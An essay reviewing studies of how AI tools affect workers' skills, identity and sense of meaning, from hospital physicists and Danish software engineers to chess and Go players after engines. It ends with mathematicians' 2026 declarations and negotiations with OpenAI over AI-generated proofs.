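*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) describes the first year that a North American hospital system with five sites used an AI tool to plan radiation treatment. Doctors guide the treatment, physicists look after the machines, and dosimetrists work out how to aim the radiation at the tumour while sparing healthy organs. The tool, which the researchers call RadPlan, drafts a plan for the staff to check and adjust. The study involved 42 people: 15 doctors, 12 physicists, seven dosimetrists and eight administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

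In the early months planning was 15% faster and the plans were slightly better. "These numbers are gold," one administrator said. But a dosimetrist who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped after one or two, because the AI's plan looked good enough. A senior doctor who had always sensed when something was wrong with a complicated plan said this happened less often, and told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month at least three dosimetrists admitted they had become worse at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI, they managed it but took longer than they used to.

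Early on, staff had called RadPlan a "teammate" or an "assistant", but later they worried about becoming "AI babysitters", "button-pushers" and "bystanders in their own practice". Ehsan and colleagues call this fear of becoming interchangeable "identity commoditization". The specialists feared being "hollowed out; still employed, but with diminished meaning", rather than losing their jobs. One asked what the point of all that training was if the job became signing off the AI's work. Some suspected that managers would come to see them as expensive supervisors for the software, but no manager acted on such a view during the year.

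The specialists described two losses that can occur separately. Their intuition was rusting, which affects what a doctor can do, and they felt like bystanders, which affects whether a doctor thinks it matters that she does the work. A surgeon whose hands have slowed may still be sure that her patients need her. Ehsan and colleagues recorded both complaints but measured neither, apart from the informal planning exercise, and they had no similar hospital without the tool for comparison. Before the researchers won their trust, many participants had also expected AI to sideline or replace them.

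After the first complaints, the researchers also changed the situation they were studying by adding a display that showed which colleagues had accepted or altered the AI's plans, and why. Staff found it helpful. One physicist enjoyed watching colleagues correct the AI's mistakes and said, "It also reassures me that I am still needed." This reassurance depends on the AI making mistakes, so it will probably weaken as the tools improve.

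*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a review of long-term risks by Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), already cites this study as one of three sources for the risk that users will lose their sense of ownership and purpose at work. The hospital study is a careful account of one hospital system, but nobody has yet shown how common the same sequence is.

### A software company one year in

Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, studied a Danish company, which they call SoftHouse, with 1,200 employees who write software for public health, taxation and government. The company introduced AI tools in January 2025 and settled on Claude Code and Claude Desktop after dropping GitHub Copilot, whose code the engineers found poor. Using the tools was optional, but each project had an "AI ambassador", and staff assessed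 themselves on a five-level "maturity" scale whose top level meant handing whole chains of work to AI agents.

A year later the researchers interviewed 21 people for about 50 minutes each. They found little opposition to AI itself. People who used it sparingly usually did so because of clients' rules, a lack of time or a lack of good uses for it in their role. But the interviewees also described five negative psychological effects. The table shows how many people mentioned each one.

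| Cost | What people described | Software engineers (of 10) | Everyone else (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty distress | Tools that change too fast for anyone to settle into a way of working | 10 | 6 |
| Accountability anxiety | Answering for work they can't fully vouch for | 10 | 3 |
| Cognitive load intensification | The effort of checking what the AI produced | 7 | 1 |
| Craft identity disruption | Losing the activity that had defined them as professionals | 10 | 1 |
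| Meaning and satisfaction erosion | Less pride, enjoyment and ownership | 10 | 2 |

Disruption to people's identity as skilled workers and a weakening sense of meaning come closest to existential distress. One engineer said that writing code was who he had been, and that now he was "a software engineer who prompts an AI and then reads the code". Another had worked hard at keyboard shortcuts and at finding his way around a large body of code, and had been proud of it, but said these skills weren't that important any more.

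Architects, who design the overall structure of a system, were among the keenest users. One said he suddenly had "a developer in my back pocket" and could build prototypes himself, but he also called himself a "prompt monkey" and complained that AI was taking away the fun parts. An engineer who tests software liked working with AI because it pointed out gaps in her tests and she still decided what to test.

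Alami and colleagues suggest that the harm depends less on how much people use AI than on whether it takes over the work in which they use their expertise. They call this "agency displacement". It would also explain why mathematicians who care most about proving theorems are more distressed than those who mainly want to know the answers. But the comparison between roles rests on three architects, three testers and five managers, so the idea is still a hypothesis.

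### How far the interviews carry

All ten engineers studied at SoftHouse reported a loss of meaning, but they had volunteered, so their answers don't show how common the feeling is at the company. Even if only one in 20 of its roughly 600 software engineers felt this way, there would be 30 of them, more than enough to supply the ten volunteers. The same result from ten engineers picked at random would be strong evidence that at least three-quarters of the company's engineers felt a loss of meaning.

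The sample could also be biased the other way, because some unhappy engineers may have preferred not to tell the director of the company's AI programme that they wanted to talk. She recruited through project managers, took part herself and knew who the other participants were. The researchers were also looking for adverse experiences, which they called costs, and their interview guide asked about concerns. They didn't try to weigh these costs against the pleasures of the new tools. Nineteen of the 21 participants had spent at least ten years in the industry, so the interviews provide little evidence about people who learned to program with AI.

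Unlike a questionnaire, interviews like these can still show what the loss consists of, and that it can affect people who like the tools, use them well and still have their jobs. A manager who looked only at how many engineers had adopted AI or how much code they produced would miss it.

### Experiments on confidence and ownership

Researchers can test whether AI causes such feelings by deciding who uses it. Zhang, Wang and Li (2025), in *The Neurophysiological Paradox of AI-Induced Frustration*, taught 58 design students in Wuhan basic programming for three and a half hours. The next day the students had three hours to program an interactive poster on the theme of healing. Half could ask a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu to write the code. Before and after the task, all the students rated their own creative ability on a five-point scale.

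Among the students with the chatbot, confidence in using creativity to solve problems fell from 4.10 to 3.67, or about 0.65 standard deviations. Their answers to the other three questions fell by similar amounts, while the ratings of the students without AI barely moved. The students with the chatbot probably lost confidence because it often failed and they didn't know how to correct it. Two couldn't finish because its code wouldn't run, one said that "the AI is useless", and expert judges rated the AI group's posters as less creative. The result may not apply to people whose AI works well, such as a mathematician whose system proves a theorem at the first attempt.

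In 2026 Lee, Yin and colleagues gave 269 people writing tasks suited to their occupations. Some wrote unaided, some wrote a draft and then refined it with AI, and some copied and pasted the AI's text, according to Penn State. People who only copied had less confidence in their ability to do the work alone, felt less ownership of the text and found the work less meaningful. These effects were weaker when people worked actively with the AI. The team also surveyed 270 people in a follow-up, according to beSpacific's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness*.

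Unsurprisingly, people who paste in a text don't feel it is theirs. They might feel the same if they had copied it from a colleague, but none of the three groups did that, so the result may be more about having nothing to do than about AI. Active use may also have reduced the loss without removing it. With about 90 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, so a smaller loss among the active users could have gone unnoticed.

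A much larger experiment suggests that the AI label alone matters little to people's sense of meaning. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, ran the slogan experiment that Brookings described with 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. Believing that AI had written the slogans lowered the perceived meaning of the task by only 0.07 standard deviations. It had more effect on effort, as the share of people who offered their own slogan fell by 3.4 percentage points, or 13%, mostly because of the Dutch sample. As Brookings cautions, the participants judged finished slogans and did not work with an AI system themselves. Their task was closer to reading AI's output than to handing over their own jobs.

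Job satisfaction seems to offer some protection. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 408 participants in which using AI reduced people's sense of meaning and ownership, but less so among those who were happy with their work. This makes the SoftHouse engineers more puzzling, since they seem to have loved their work. Perhaps satisfaction protects people less when it comes from the task that AI takes over than when it comes from colleagues, purpose or pay.

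Experiments have also tested what happens when people stop using AI. Fortune (2025) reported that AI can make people more productive but leave them less motivated and more bored with work they do on their own. The researchers recommended that employers give people engaging tasks to do alone. Writing unaided may feel slow after an hour with a fast assistant. This boredom could pass within days, and it is much milder than believing that one's work has become pointless.

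Early effects of working with AI can fade, so the length of an experiment matters. In 2023 Noy and Zhang found that access to ChatGPT raised people's job satisfaction, but Nikolova and colleagues note that the gain had disappeared two weeks later. Unpleasant effects might fade as quickly, but experiments that last a day or two can't show whether they do. The cancer specialists' unease, by contrast, grew over months.

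### Writers who see a rival and writers who see a partner

People in the same occupation can see the same tools very differently. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) surveyed 403 Americans who write for a living, from poets to technical writers. The researchers deliberately recruited people with good and bad opinions of AI, so the sample can't show how common each opinion is. Participants rated statements such as "I consider Generative AI to be a rival at work" and others about needing to collaborate with it.

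The largest group, 146 writers, saw AI as both a rival and a collaborator. Another 108 saw mainly a collaborator, 84 saw mainly a rival and 65 saw neither. Poets and authors were more likely to see AI mainly as a rival, while technical and business writers were more likely to collaborate with it.

Writers who scored one standard deviation higher on seeing AI as a collaborator were, on average, 0.19 standard deviations more satisfied with their jobs and rated their own productivity 0.31 standard deviations higher. Seeing AI as a rival had almost no connection with either. Writers who saw AI as a rival did report putting more effort into keeping up their skills since AI arrived (0.23 standard deviations), whereas those who saw it as a collaborator didn't clearly differ from other writers in this. Writers who scored high on both attitudes reported the most effort.

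Varanasi and colleagues conclude that collaborating with AI leads to long-term skill deterioration, but their data don't show that. They surveyed people once, asked about effort rather than testing skill, and found no sign that collaborators made less effort than before. The writers they surveyed also had high job satisfaction, averaging 5.92 out of 7. People who already enjoy their jobs may be readier to see AI as a partner, so the attitude could be a result of satisfaction as much as a cause of it. Employers' policies may matter too. Of the writers who strongly saw AI as both a partner and a rival, 59% said that their workplace encouraged AI, while workplaces that discouraged it were most common among those who saw it only as a rival.

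*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites findings that people find work more meaningful when they treat AI as a teammate, take part in decisions and remain accountable for the outcome. The SoftHouse engineers also remained accountable, but this made them anxious. One said of AI, "It eases the load, but it increases the anxiety of doing something wrong." Control probably explains the difference. People can take pride in answering for their own decisions, but the engineers had to answer for code they hadn't written and couldn't always follow.

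### Large surveys of workers

Large surveys have so far found very little of the decline in workers' wellbeing that would be expected if AI were draining the meaning from work in general. Nikolova and colleagues summarise two of the main studies. Giuntella and colleagues (2025) found that people in occupations more exposed to AI were generally no less satisfied with their jobs or lives, and might be slightly more satisfied with their health, but those who worked directly with AI reported slightly lower wellbeing. In Finland, Bryson and colleagues (2026) found no relationship between intensity of AI use and job satisfaction, and heavier users were slightly more engaged in their work. Similarly, the WorkAI project found that frequent use was not associated with greater exhaustion.

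These results make it unlikely that AI has already done great harm to the average worker, but the average worker hardly uses it. Early in 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, yet this use took up only 5.2% of all working hours, and between 1.5% and 2.8% in the European countries surveyed. If AI had transformed the work of one person in 20 and lowered their job satisfaction by half a standard deviation, which is a large fall, while leaving everyone else's unchanged, the average would have fallen by only 0.025 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 25,000 people in each of two groups to detect that difference reliably.

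Dilution can't explain the Finnish result as easily, because Bryson and colleagues compared people by their own use of AI. But people who hate working with AI will avoid it if they can, so the heavy users tend to be those who are content with it. The job satisfaction question also covers much besides meaning. One SoftHouse engineer said that losing the enjoyment of coding was "not a nice feeling", but he might still be satisfied with his salary, colleagues and hours. These studies also mostly describe work before AI agents could finish tasks that take a skilled programmer a day, and the engineers who now hand over such tasks are the most likely to be affected.

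### Separating the causes

People who say that AI has spoiled their work may be describing several troubles that arrived at the same time. Staff at SoftHouse described at least four:

- The AI had taken over the part they enjoyed. An engineer said that the finished product "feels like something I didn't make anymore".
- The company kept pushing them to use it. One engineer couldn't remember a company briefing that wasn't about AI.
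- They feared for their jobs. A test manager thought that fear was motivating everybody to use AI, and said that "a tester is easier to fire than an architect".
- They were losing practice. One engineer wondered whether he would still be good at programming if he lost access to AI, and began each day by writing some code by hand.

The difference matters because each problem has a different remedy. If pressure from the company is to blame, the company could drop its maturity scale. Guaranteed employment would help the tester but not an engineer who misses writing code. Alami and colleagues treat AI itself as the source of the problems, and the company's pressure and unclear rules as conditions that make them worse. This is plausible, but it relies on participants' own explanations, and the researchers say their model doesn't establish causes.

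The people in Lee and colleagues' experiment had no manager urging them on and no job at stake, but those who copied the AI's text still felt less ownership. So handing over a task can cause a small, immediate loss even without those pressures. The hospital staff took up RadPlan readily and none lost their jobs over it, but they grew uneasy as their skills faded. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects of AI* explains why lack of practice might cause this unease. People gain confidence in their abilities by succeeding at things, so an employee who hands the critical tasks to AI has fewer successes to draw on.

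In *Technostress in the Age of AI*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) asked 121 software professionals in 26 countries three separate questions, about the strain of using and adapting to AI, how it had changed their technical work, and their future careers. They conclude that the pressure goes well beyond learning new tools. Asking separately makes it harder to mistake worry about a career for dislike of the tools, but the answers can't show how people would feel if only one of the three changed.

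An experiment inside a company could show whether working with AI takes the meaning out of work. Suppose a firm of SoftHouse's size has 150 teams of eight people. It picks 17 teams at random to wait a year for the AI tools and gives the tools to the other 133 straight away. For each of those 133 teams, three separate coin tosses decide whether managers set targets for AI use, whether the team receives a written promise of no redundancies for two years, and whether it spends one day a week working without AI. Everyone rates how meaningful their work is before the start and every month afterwards, and completes a test task unaided at the beginning and the end.

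Comparing teams that had targets with teams that didn't would show the effect of pressure, because random assignment would have spread the job promises and practice days evenly between them. Similar comparisons would show the effects of job security and practice. To measure the effect of the tool itself, the researchers would compare the waiting teams with the 17 or so that had the tools, no targets, a promise of secure employment and a weekly day of practice. If people came to find their work less meaningful even under these conditions, better management alone would be unlikely to solve the problem.

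No company seems to have tried this, and it would be hard to do well. Teams talk to each other, so the waiting teams might start to worry before they had used the tools. The tools would also change during the year. The job promise would be the weakest part, because few software companies in 2026 could convincingly promise anyone two years of work.

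## Whether people keep valuing human skill after machines surpass it

Chess players have lived for almost thirty years with machines that beat even their champions, whereas software engineers have worked beside capable AI for a year or two. People often console programmers and mathematicians by pointing out that people still play chess. Even Mond, who is gloomy about nearly everything else, accepts this point. But chess players and mathematicians earn their living in different ways and need different things from their subject, so some of this reassurance may not apply to mathematicians.

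### Chess after Deep Blue

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. By the early 2000s, leading players said they couldn't beat the best chess programs running on an ordinary PC (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024, *Computers and chess masters*).

Tournament chess kept growing after Garry Kasparov lost to the computer Deep Blue in May 1997. The international federation, FIDE, rates people who play in serious tournaments. Its old lists, archived online by OlimpBase, contain 21,004 rated players in July 1996, 24,359 in July 1997 and 31,802 in July 1999. The list grew by 16% in the year that included the match, and by 15% and 13% in the next two years.

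Long-term counts of rated players overstate the growth of chess. *Historical chess statistics (1)*, from the chess publisher ChessBase, counted 15,139 rated players in 1993, and its *Chess Statistics Today* counted 502,209 in 2025. But in 1993 a player needed a rating of at least 2000, the level of a very strong club player. FIDE later cut the minimum to 1000, then raised it to 1400 in 2024, according to vladchess's *FIDE Ratings Revisited*. Many of the added players are weaker ones whom the older lists left out. Of the roughly 486,000 players on the list in January 2025, about 292,000 were inactive, according to Chess for All Ages' *FIDE Rating List* (2025).

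Online chess is very popular. Chess.com has over 250 million members, of whom 10 million are active on a given day, according to CVC, an investment firm that has agreed to buy a stake in it. On 17 February 2026, people played just over 23 million games there against other people, according to the company's *State of Chess* (2026). The internet, the pandemic and a popular television series about a chess prodigy probably explain more of this than engines do, but engines have sometimes attracted players too. In January 2023, Chess.com introduced Mittens, a strong bot that looked like a kitten. People played more than 850 million games on the site that month, 40% more than in any earlier month, according to *How AI Transformed Chess*, a timeline on a personal website.

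The same timeline puts the peak audience for the 2024 world championship match at 10 million. Professional incomes are less impressive. The best teachers often charge more than $100 an hour, but even the stars' earnings are small beside Chess.com's revenue, according to Sherwood News' *How the Chess.com empire makes more than $100M a year*. The prize fund was $3 million for the 1990 title match between Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov and $2.5 million for the 2024 match, which is about a third as much after inflation. Two matches can't show a trend, and late Cold War rivalry probably made the earlier one easier to sell, but these figures don't support the claim that engines left professional players better off.

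Chess is good evidence that the value of a skill lies partly in play. But most of the evidence concerns amateurs, who had little to lose. A club player who could never have beaten Kasparov was no worse off when a computer did. Only the few players who had been the best in the world were in a position like that of a leading mathematician, and the clearest testimony from one of them comes from Go.

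### Lee Sedol and the players who stayed

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and compete to surround territory. Lee Sedol of South Korea turned professional at 12 and became the best player of his generation. In March 2016, at 33, he lost four of five games to AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind. He retired in 2019.

Lee gave his reasons most fully in a New York Times interview, reprinted in The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024). He had seen Go as an art in which players express their personality and style, and the machine won without any of that. "I could no longer enjoy the game," he said. "So I retired." He also missed having an opponent. The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall* reports that he compared the match to hitting a tennis ball against a wall and said that learning Go from AI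 was like looking at the answer sheet. Josephine Yu had a similar fear about mathematics, that machines talking to machines would take over the conversation.

Lee Sedol had put it more mildly in 2020, saying on television that AlphaGo "influenced" his decision to retire, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*. He may have had other reasons, and the story may have become simpler with retelling.

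Lee's case supports the view that something irreplaceable can be lost, at least for one person. He was rich and famous, and he has since founded a chain of Go academies for children, so money can't have been his main problem. AlphaGo took away his belief that the best players were close to the best possible Go, though he could still play other people. His case fits the threat explanation equally well, because AlphaGo had surpassed him at the ability most central to his sense of himself.

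Ten years after the AlphaGo match, Lee Se-dol sounds calmer, though he hasn't gone back to tournaments. In an August interview, he said that he too had lost his job to AI and that there was no need to panic (Yeon Ji-an, 2026, *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람...당황할 필요없다*). In October the Korean broadcaster KBS presented *Unemployed Lee Se-dol*, a five-part series in which he washes the windows of tall buildings and delivers yogurt drinks, work that AI can't yet do (Lee Yoon-seo, 2026, *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo*). In July he told business leaders that conviction, philosophy and narrative are things "only humans have" (Jo Eun-hyo, 2026, *The Match of the Century Against AlphaGo*). Santoro and Monin's findings suggest that people who have just read about AI's progress are likely to make this kind of claim. Lee now makes part of his living by talking about AI, so his calm may be partly professional.

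Most professional Go players never quit, and they now train with AI. Lee Sedol's older brother is one of them. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) calls AI a boon to the game because Lee's defeat made Go famous and AI gave students better teachers.

### How people play Go now

Professional Go players record their games, so researchers can measure how human play changed. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. The researchers used KataGo, a free program far stronger than any person, to simulate 10,000 continuations for each decision, and scored each move by comparing its chance of winning with that of KataGo's choice. Human play hardly improved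 in the 66 years before AlphaGo, then improved quickly after 2016.

The team also looked for the first move in each game that made it differ from every earlier game in the records. After AlphaGo, these moves came earlier and were much better. They had scored on average 0.61 points lower on the quality index than familiar moves, and the gap shrank to about 0.09.

Players seem to have done more than memorise the machine's moves, despite Lee's remark about the answer sheet. Shin and colleagues found that about 60% of moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and that these moves improved too. Moves after the twentieth also improved, and by then 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before. Another study by Shin's team, summarised by Bilalić and colleagues, compared players who could train with a strong free engine with players in the Korean army who couldn't. The army players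 showed no significant improvement, so practice with the engine probably caused the other players' improvement.

Beheim's findings are less dramatic. He studied 118,348 games between people, played from 1600 to 2024, and tracked the first two moves, which largely determine the type of opening. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018 but was soon changing no faster than before AlphaGo. Young Japanese professionals had caused a much greater upheaval in the 1930s. One popular family of openings is also less varied than it was before AI. The two studies are compatible, because players could be trying new moves within familiar openings.

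Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports a debate over lost creativity and says that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, chooses the same move as AI more than 37% of the time. That figure shows little by itself, because about 40% of all moves in Shin and colleagues' data, which go back to 1950, matched KataGo's choice.

Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo also shows that people still care how good a human can be. In July 2026 he won two of three public games against the program with a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* celebrated the result. He would have had almost no chance on equal terms. Beheim puts the best human rating below 3,900, and one version of AlphaGo reached 5,185. With that gap, the weaker player should win about one game in 1,600. The American teacher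 Nate Morse, whom Lantz interviewed for *go lives*, was still thrilled, because professionals given the same head start usually lose about nine in ten games against another strong program. In the second game Shin played a complicated sequence perfectly because he had learned the answers from KataGo. Two wealthy Korean fans paid for the match and hope to stage one every year.

### Pictures, poems and songs

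Audiences for art often prefer human work even when they can't tell it apart from a machine's. Psychologists test this by showing people the same work labelled as either human-made or machine-made. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviews 18 listener studies with varying results.

| Listeners | What they heard | What happened when researchers credited AI |
|---|---|---|
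| 120 | One classical piano recording, credited to a pianist or to an AI piano | Listeners liked it less and found it less moving and engaging |
| 50 and 372, in two experiments | The same music, described as human or AI in origin | Less appreciation and weaker emotion, above all among people who think creativity uniquely human |
| 99 and 300, in two studies | Instrumental pieces by people and by an AI program | Listeners imagined fewer stories, whoever had composed the piece |
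| 136 to 399, in five experiments | Classical and electronic music by people | Lower ratings for classical music, little or no effect for some electronic music |
| 64 | Eight AI-generated pop songs | No general penalty, and slightly more positive emotion |

The bias is common but depends on the kind of music. The second row is the most relevant here because it links the low ratings to a belief about human beings. In that pair of experiments, listeners who thought AI had made the music also showed bodily changes that the researchers interpreted as a response to threat, which supports the view that people are defending human uniqueness. Dolese (2026), in *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, offers a different explanation, that people value a work partly as the trace of somebody's effort and intention and can't find that trace in a machine's output. Both explanations could apply to the same listener.

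Outside the laboratory, art rarely has a reliable label saying who or what made it. In autumn 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 24 made by people and 26 by AI, and asked readers to say which were which. The median reader got 60% right. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of all 11,123 participants, 9,152 of whom had named a favourite picture and judged whether a person or AI made it.

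People thought a human had made their favourite picture 76.6% of the time, while other participants thought a human had made the same pictures only 54.6% of the time. Chen and colleagues estimated the difference at 22.1 percentage points after adjusting for how often each person answered "human" and how human each picture looked to everyone. The difference was about the same whether a person or AI had made the favourite. Among the people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and 80% of those believed a person had made it.

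The people who judged the pictures were volunteers who read the same blog, and the organiser had left out AI pictures with obvious flaws. They also chose a favourite after judging all the pictures, so some may have picked from the ones they had already decided were human. Chen and colleagues therefore reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems before guessing who wrote each. The better people thought a poem was, the more likely they were to credit a human. Yet they rated the AI poems at 5.30 out of 7 and those by poets such as Shakespeare and Dickinson at 4.18. In two other groups, readers who believed that named poets had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than readers who believed that AI had. This difference was smaller than the AI poems' lead of 1.12 points.

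Figures from the music streaming service Deezer look more encouraging for musicians. In October 2026 the company reported that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, but that they accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams. That low share is partly a result of Deezer's own rules, because it labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. Most new songs by unknown human musicians also find few listeners.

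The evidence from art counts against the commodity view when buyers know who made a work, because they don't treat human and machine versions as interchangeable, but it supports that view when they don't know. An illustrator can benefit from people's preference for human work only if they can recognise it, and at present many value machine work as if a person had made it. Labels and filters could change that, as long as someone can check them.

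### Paying for the player or for the result

People watch chess, and some pay to watch, to see what a person can do. Engines play better, but few people watch them. Tournament organisers ban engines during play, and Chess.com uses monitoring software in some of its prize events to catch cheats. Professional players' income therefore depends on this ban.

People who hire mathematicians, physicists and programmers mostly want a result. A company that needs working software has no reason to ban the tool that writes it, and a mathematics journal that refused AI proofs would turn away true theorems. Mathematicians could hold contests without computers, as school students do at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but contests would provide a living for only a few stars. Teaching is a better hope, since people may keep paying human teachers, as chess students do.

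Correspondence chess is a closer parallel to research than tournament chess is, because players in its main international competitions have days for each move and may consult engines. Nearly all games between the leading players now end in draws, and few people other than the players follow them. People still enjoy playing, but no one can make a career of it. The popularity of chess is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to activities where nobody can, or wants to, exclude machines.

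Buyers also value human presence in some other kinds of work. Concertgoers want a human performer, and many patients want a doctor who listens. Performers and doctors are therefore in a position closer to that of chess players than mathematicians, although patients also want the correct diagnosis.

### Fresh positions and settled theorems

AlphaGo left much of Go unexplored. The first seven moves can be played in about 94 quadrillion ways, by Beheim's count, and two professionals who play a game today will almost certainly reach a position nobody has seen before. According to Lantz, perhaps no physically possible computer could play Go perfectly. Players can therefore keep making modest discoveries all their lives, and each game has a point because somebody will win it.

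A theorem needs proving only once, so after AI settled Barnette's conjecture, Jake Boggan could no longer be the person who answered the question, though he could still look for his own proof. Mathematicians can always invent new questions, and Baker expects to, but Tao worries that few of these questions would teach anyone anything. Having an opponent makes even an ordinary Go position worth thinking about, whereas a mathematical question has to be worth thinking about in itself. The evidence from games therefore does little to weaken Hampshire's argument about original discovery, though it does count against the broader claim that people lose interest in any skill at which machines excel.

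Lee's complaint about the answer sheet comes closer to Hampshire's. Leading chess players used to search for new opening moves themselves, but engines now supply many of them. Some players welcome the change. Bilalić and colleagues quote the former world champion Magnus Carlsen saying in 2019 that DeepMind's program AlphaZero had influenced him to become a very different player, and that it had "been a great ride". But Carlsen could use those ideas to win games against other people, while a mathematician who takes an idea from AI has no opponent to use it against.

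### Learning from a stronger machine

Young players have gained a great deal from chess engines, which are always available and show a child at once which move was wrong. Research cited by Bilalić and colleagues found that in the 1980s, West German players, who could buy chess computers, improved more than Soviet players, who mostly couldn't. Bobby Fischer became a grandmaster, the highest title in chess, at 15 in 1958, and the record for the youngest grandmaster is now 12 years and four months. Bilalić and colleagues' own analysis of 11.6 million decisions by elite players found that the quality of their moves rose steadily over four decades, but only the youngest of these players made marked gains when strong PC engines and the internet arrived in the late 1990s.

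AI can tutor a mathematics student in much the same way, up to a point. A 12-year-old learning chess can study positions that machines already understand, but a doctoral student has to produce something new. That requires an unsolved problem that matters a little to other people and that a beginner can solve in three or four years. Chandra and colleagues no longer regard many such problems in physics as suitable for students, except as exercises. With AI tutoring, a student may come to understand more than earlier students did but still have no thesis.

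Lee also says that AI has widened the gap between the top Go players and the rest, because the strongest make better use of it (Seoul Shinmun, *'알파고 대국' 10주년 맞은 이세돌*, 2026). He describes the difference between himself and Shin Jin-seo as that between heaven and earth (Jang Min-kwon, *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, 2026). These are one man's impressions, but he knows the game well. If he is right and mathematics goes the same way, the next generation could include some of the best-trained mathematicians ever, while many others who would once have had respectable careers find they have little to add.

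## What individuals and professions do about it

Lee Sedol gave up tournament Go after AlphaGo beat him, while most other professionals stayed and trained with AI. In 2026, mathematicians have not only changed their own habits but also drawn up declarations, founded an association and negotiated with OpenAI. Their efforts have affected how the company publishes its results, but they haven't stopped machines from reaching the results first.

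### The Leiden Declaration

The earliest of these efforts began a year before the Navier-Stokes announcement. In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians spent a week in Leiden discussing the mechanisation of mathematics. Sixteen of them then worked for eight months on a statement of principles. Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026) published it on 2 June as the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*.

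The group wants proofs to keep giving understanding as well as certainty, authors to keep taking both credit and responsibility for their results, and mathematicians to keep choosing their own questions. It asks individuals to disclose their use of AI, to track down the people whose ideas AI has reused, and to consider whether to use AI at all. It wants mathematical societies to insist on peer review and to find lawyers for members who work with companies.

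Harris (2026), who was one of the sixteen, reports in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that more than 2,100 people signed the declaration within nine days. The total has since reached 4,445. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, as did Jeremy Avigad's institute at Carnegie Mellon, which called the recommendations "intentionally modest".

The recommendations mostly concern credit and who decides what mathematicians work on. They also cover jobs and training, because the group expects AI to distort hiring and funding and thinks students will suffer most. The group mentions that some colleagues feel intimidated, but recommends nothing for a person who no longer sees the point of the work. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, objects that machine proofs will soon outnumber human ones, so credit for human work will be diluted however carefully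 people cite it. That seems right, though careful citation would still have partly answered Matt Baker's complaint about the two overlooked mathematicians in Madrid.

### Bargaining with OpenAI

Three days after that solution, 25 Fields Medal winners issued a sharper statement, which Tao (2026) posted on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They argue that solving problems was always just a means to understanding, and that companies that treat problems as a benchmark may "destroy fertile ground". They call students and ideas the profession's most precious resources. Nearly 8,000 people had endorsed the statement by 22 September.

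Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that the objections "will not age well". He pointed out that mathematicians already accept arguments too long for any one person to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages. But somebody understood each part of that proof when writing it, which isn't true of the machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

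OpenAI responded to the medallists by asking several mathematicians to form an advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group of nine unpaid members, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). The group includes Martin Hairer, who had signed the medallists' statement, and Timothy Gowers, who had declined to. Hairer (2026) explains in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that he expected the companies to put their own spin on whatever the group said, but joined partly because a refusal would have let OpenAI portray mathematicians as "out of touch luddites". One reader, Jerome Buzzi, replied that if the companies had cared about academic standards, they could easily have hired academics to teach them, and that mathematicians would do better to organise themselves.

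The group had an urgent question to settle. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September, disclosed that a model in training since 28 August had already resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. The group asked mathematicians what the company should do with the results and received over 600 replies. Its answer, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), came out on 29 September. The group asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that nobody else can use. If they had results anyway, they should release them as soon as possible, with:

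- a readable version of each proof, and citations of earlier work even where the model had found the same ideas independently;
- the model's name, the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost;
- an account of how many comparable problems the model had failed to solve;
- money to help people understand the results, which existing non-profit bodies would distribute so that the companies couldn't steer the work.

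A week later OpenAI released its 722 papers, following the advice to publish quickly but ignoring the request to stop. It gave an average computing cost rather than the figure for every result that the group had wanted. On 26 October OpenAI announced three more discoveries in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. It called the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. The experts recommended a different way of releasing each result. This is the clearest case so far of mathematicians changing what an AI company does.

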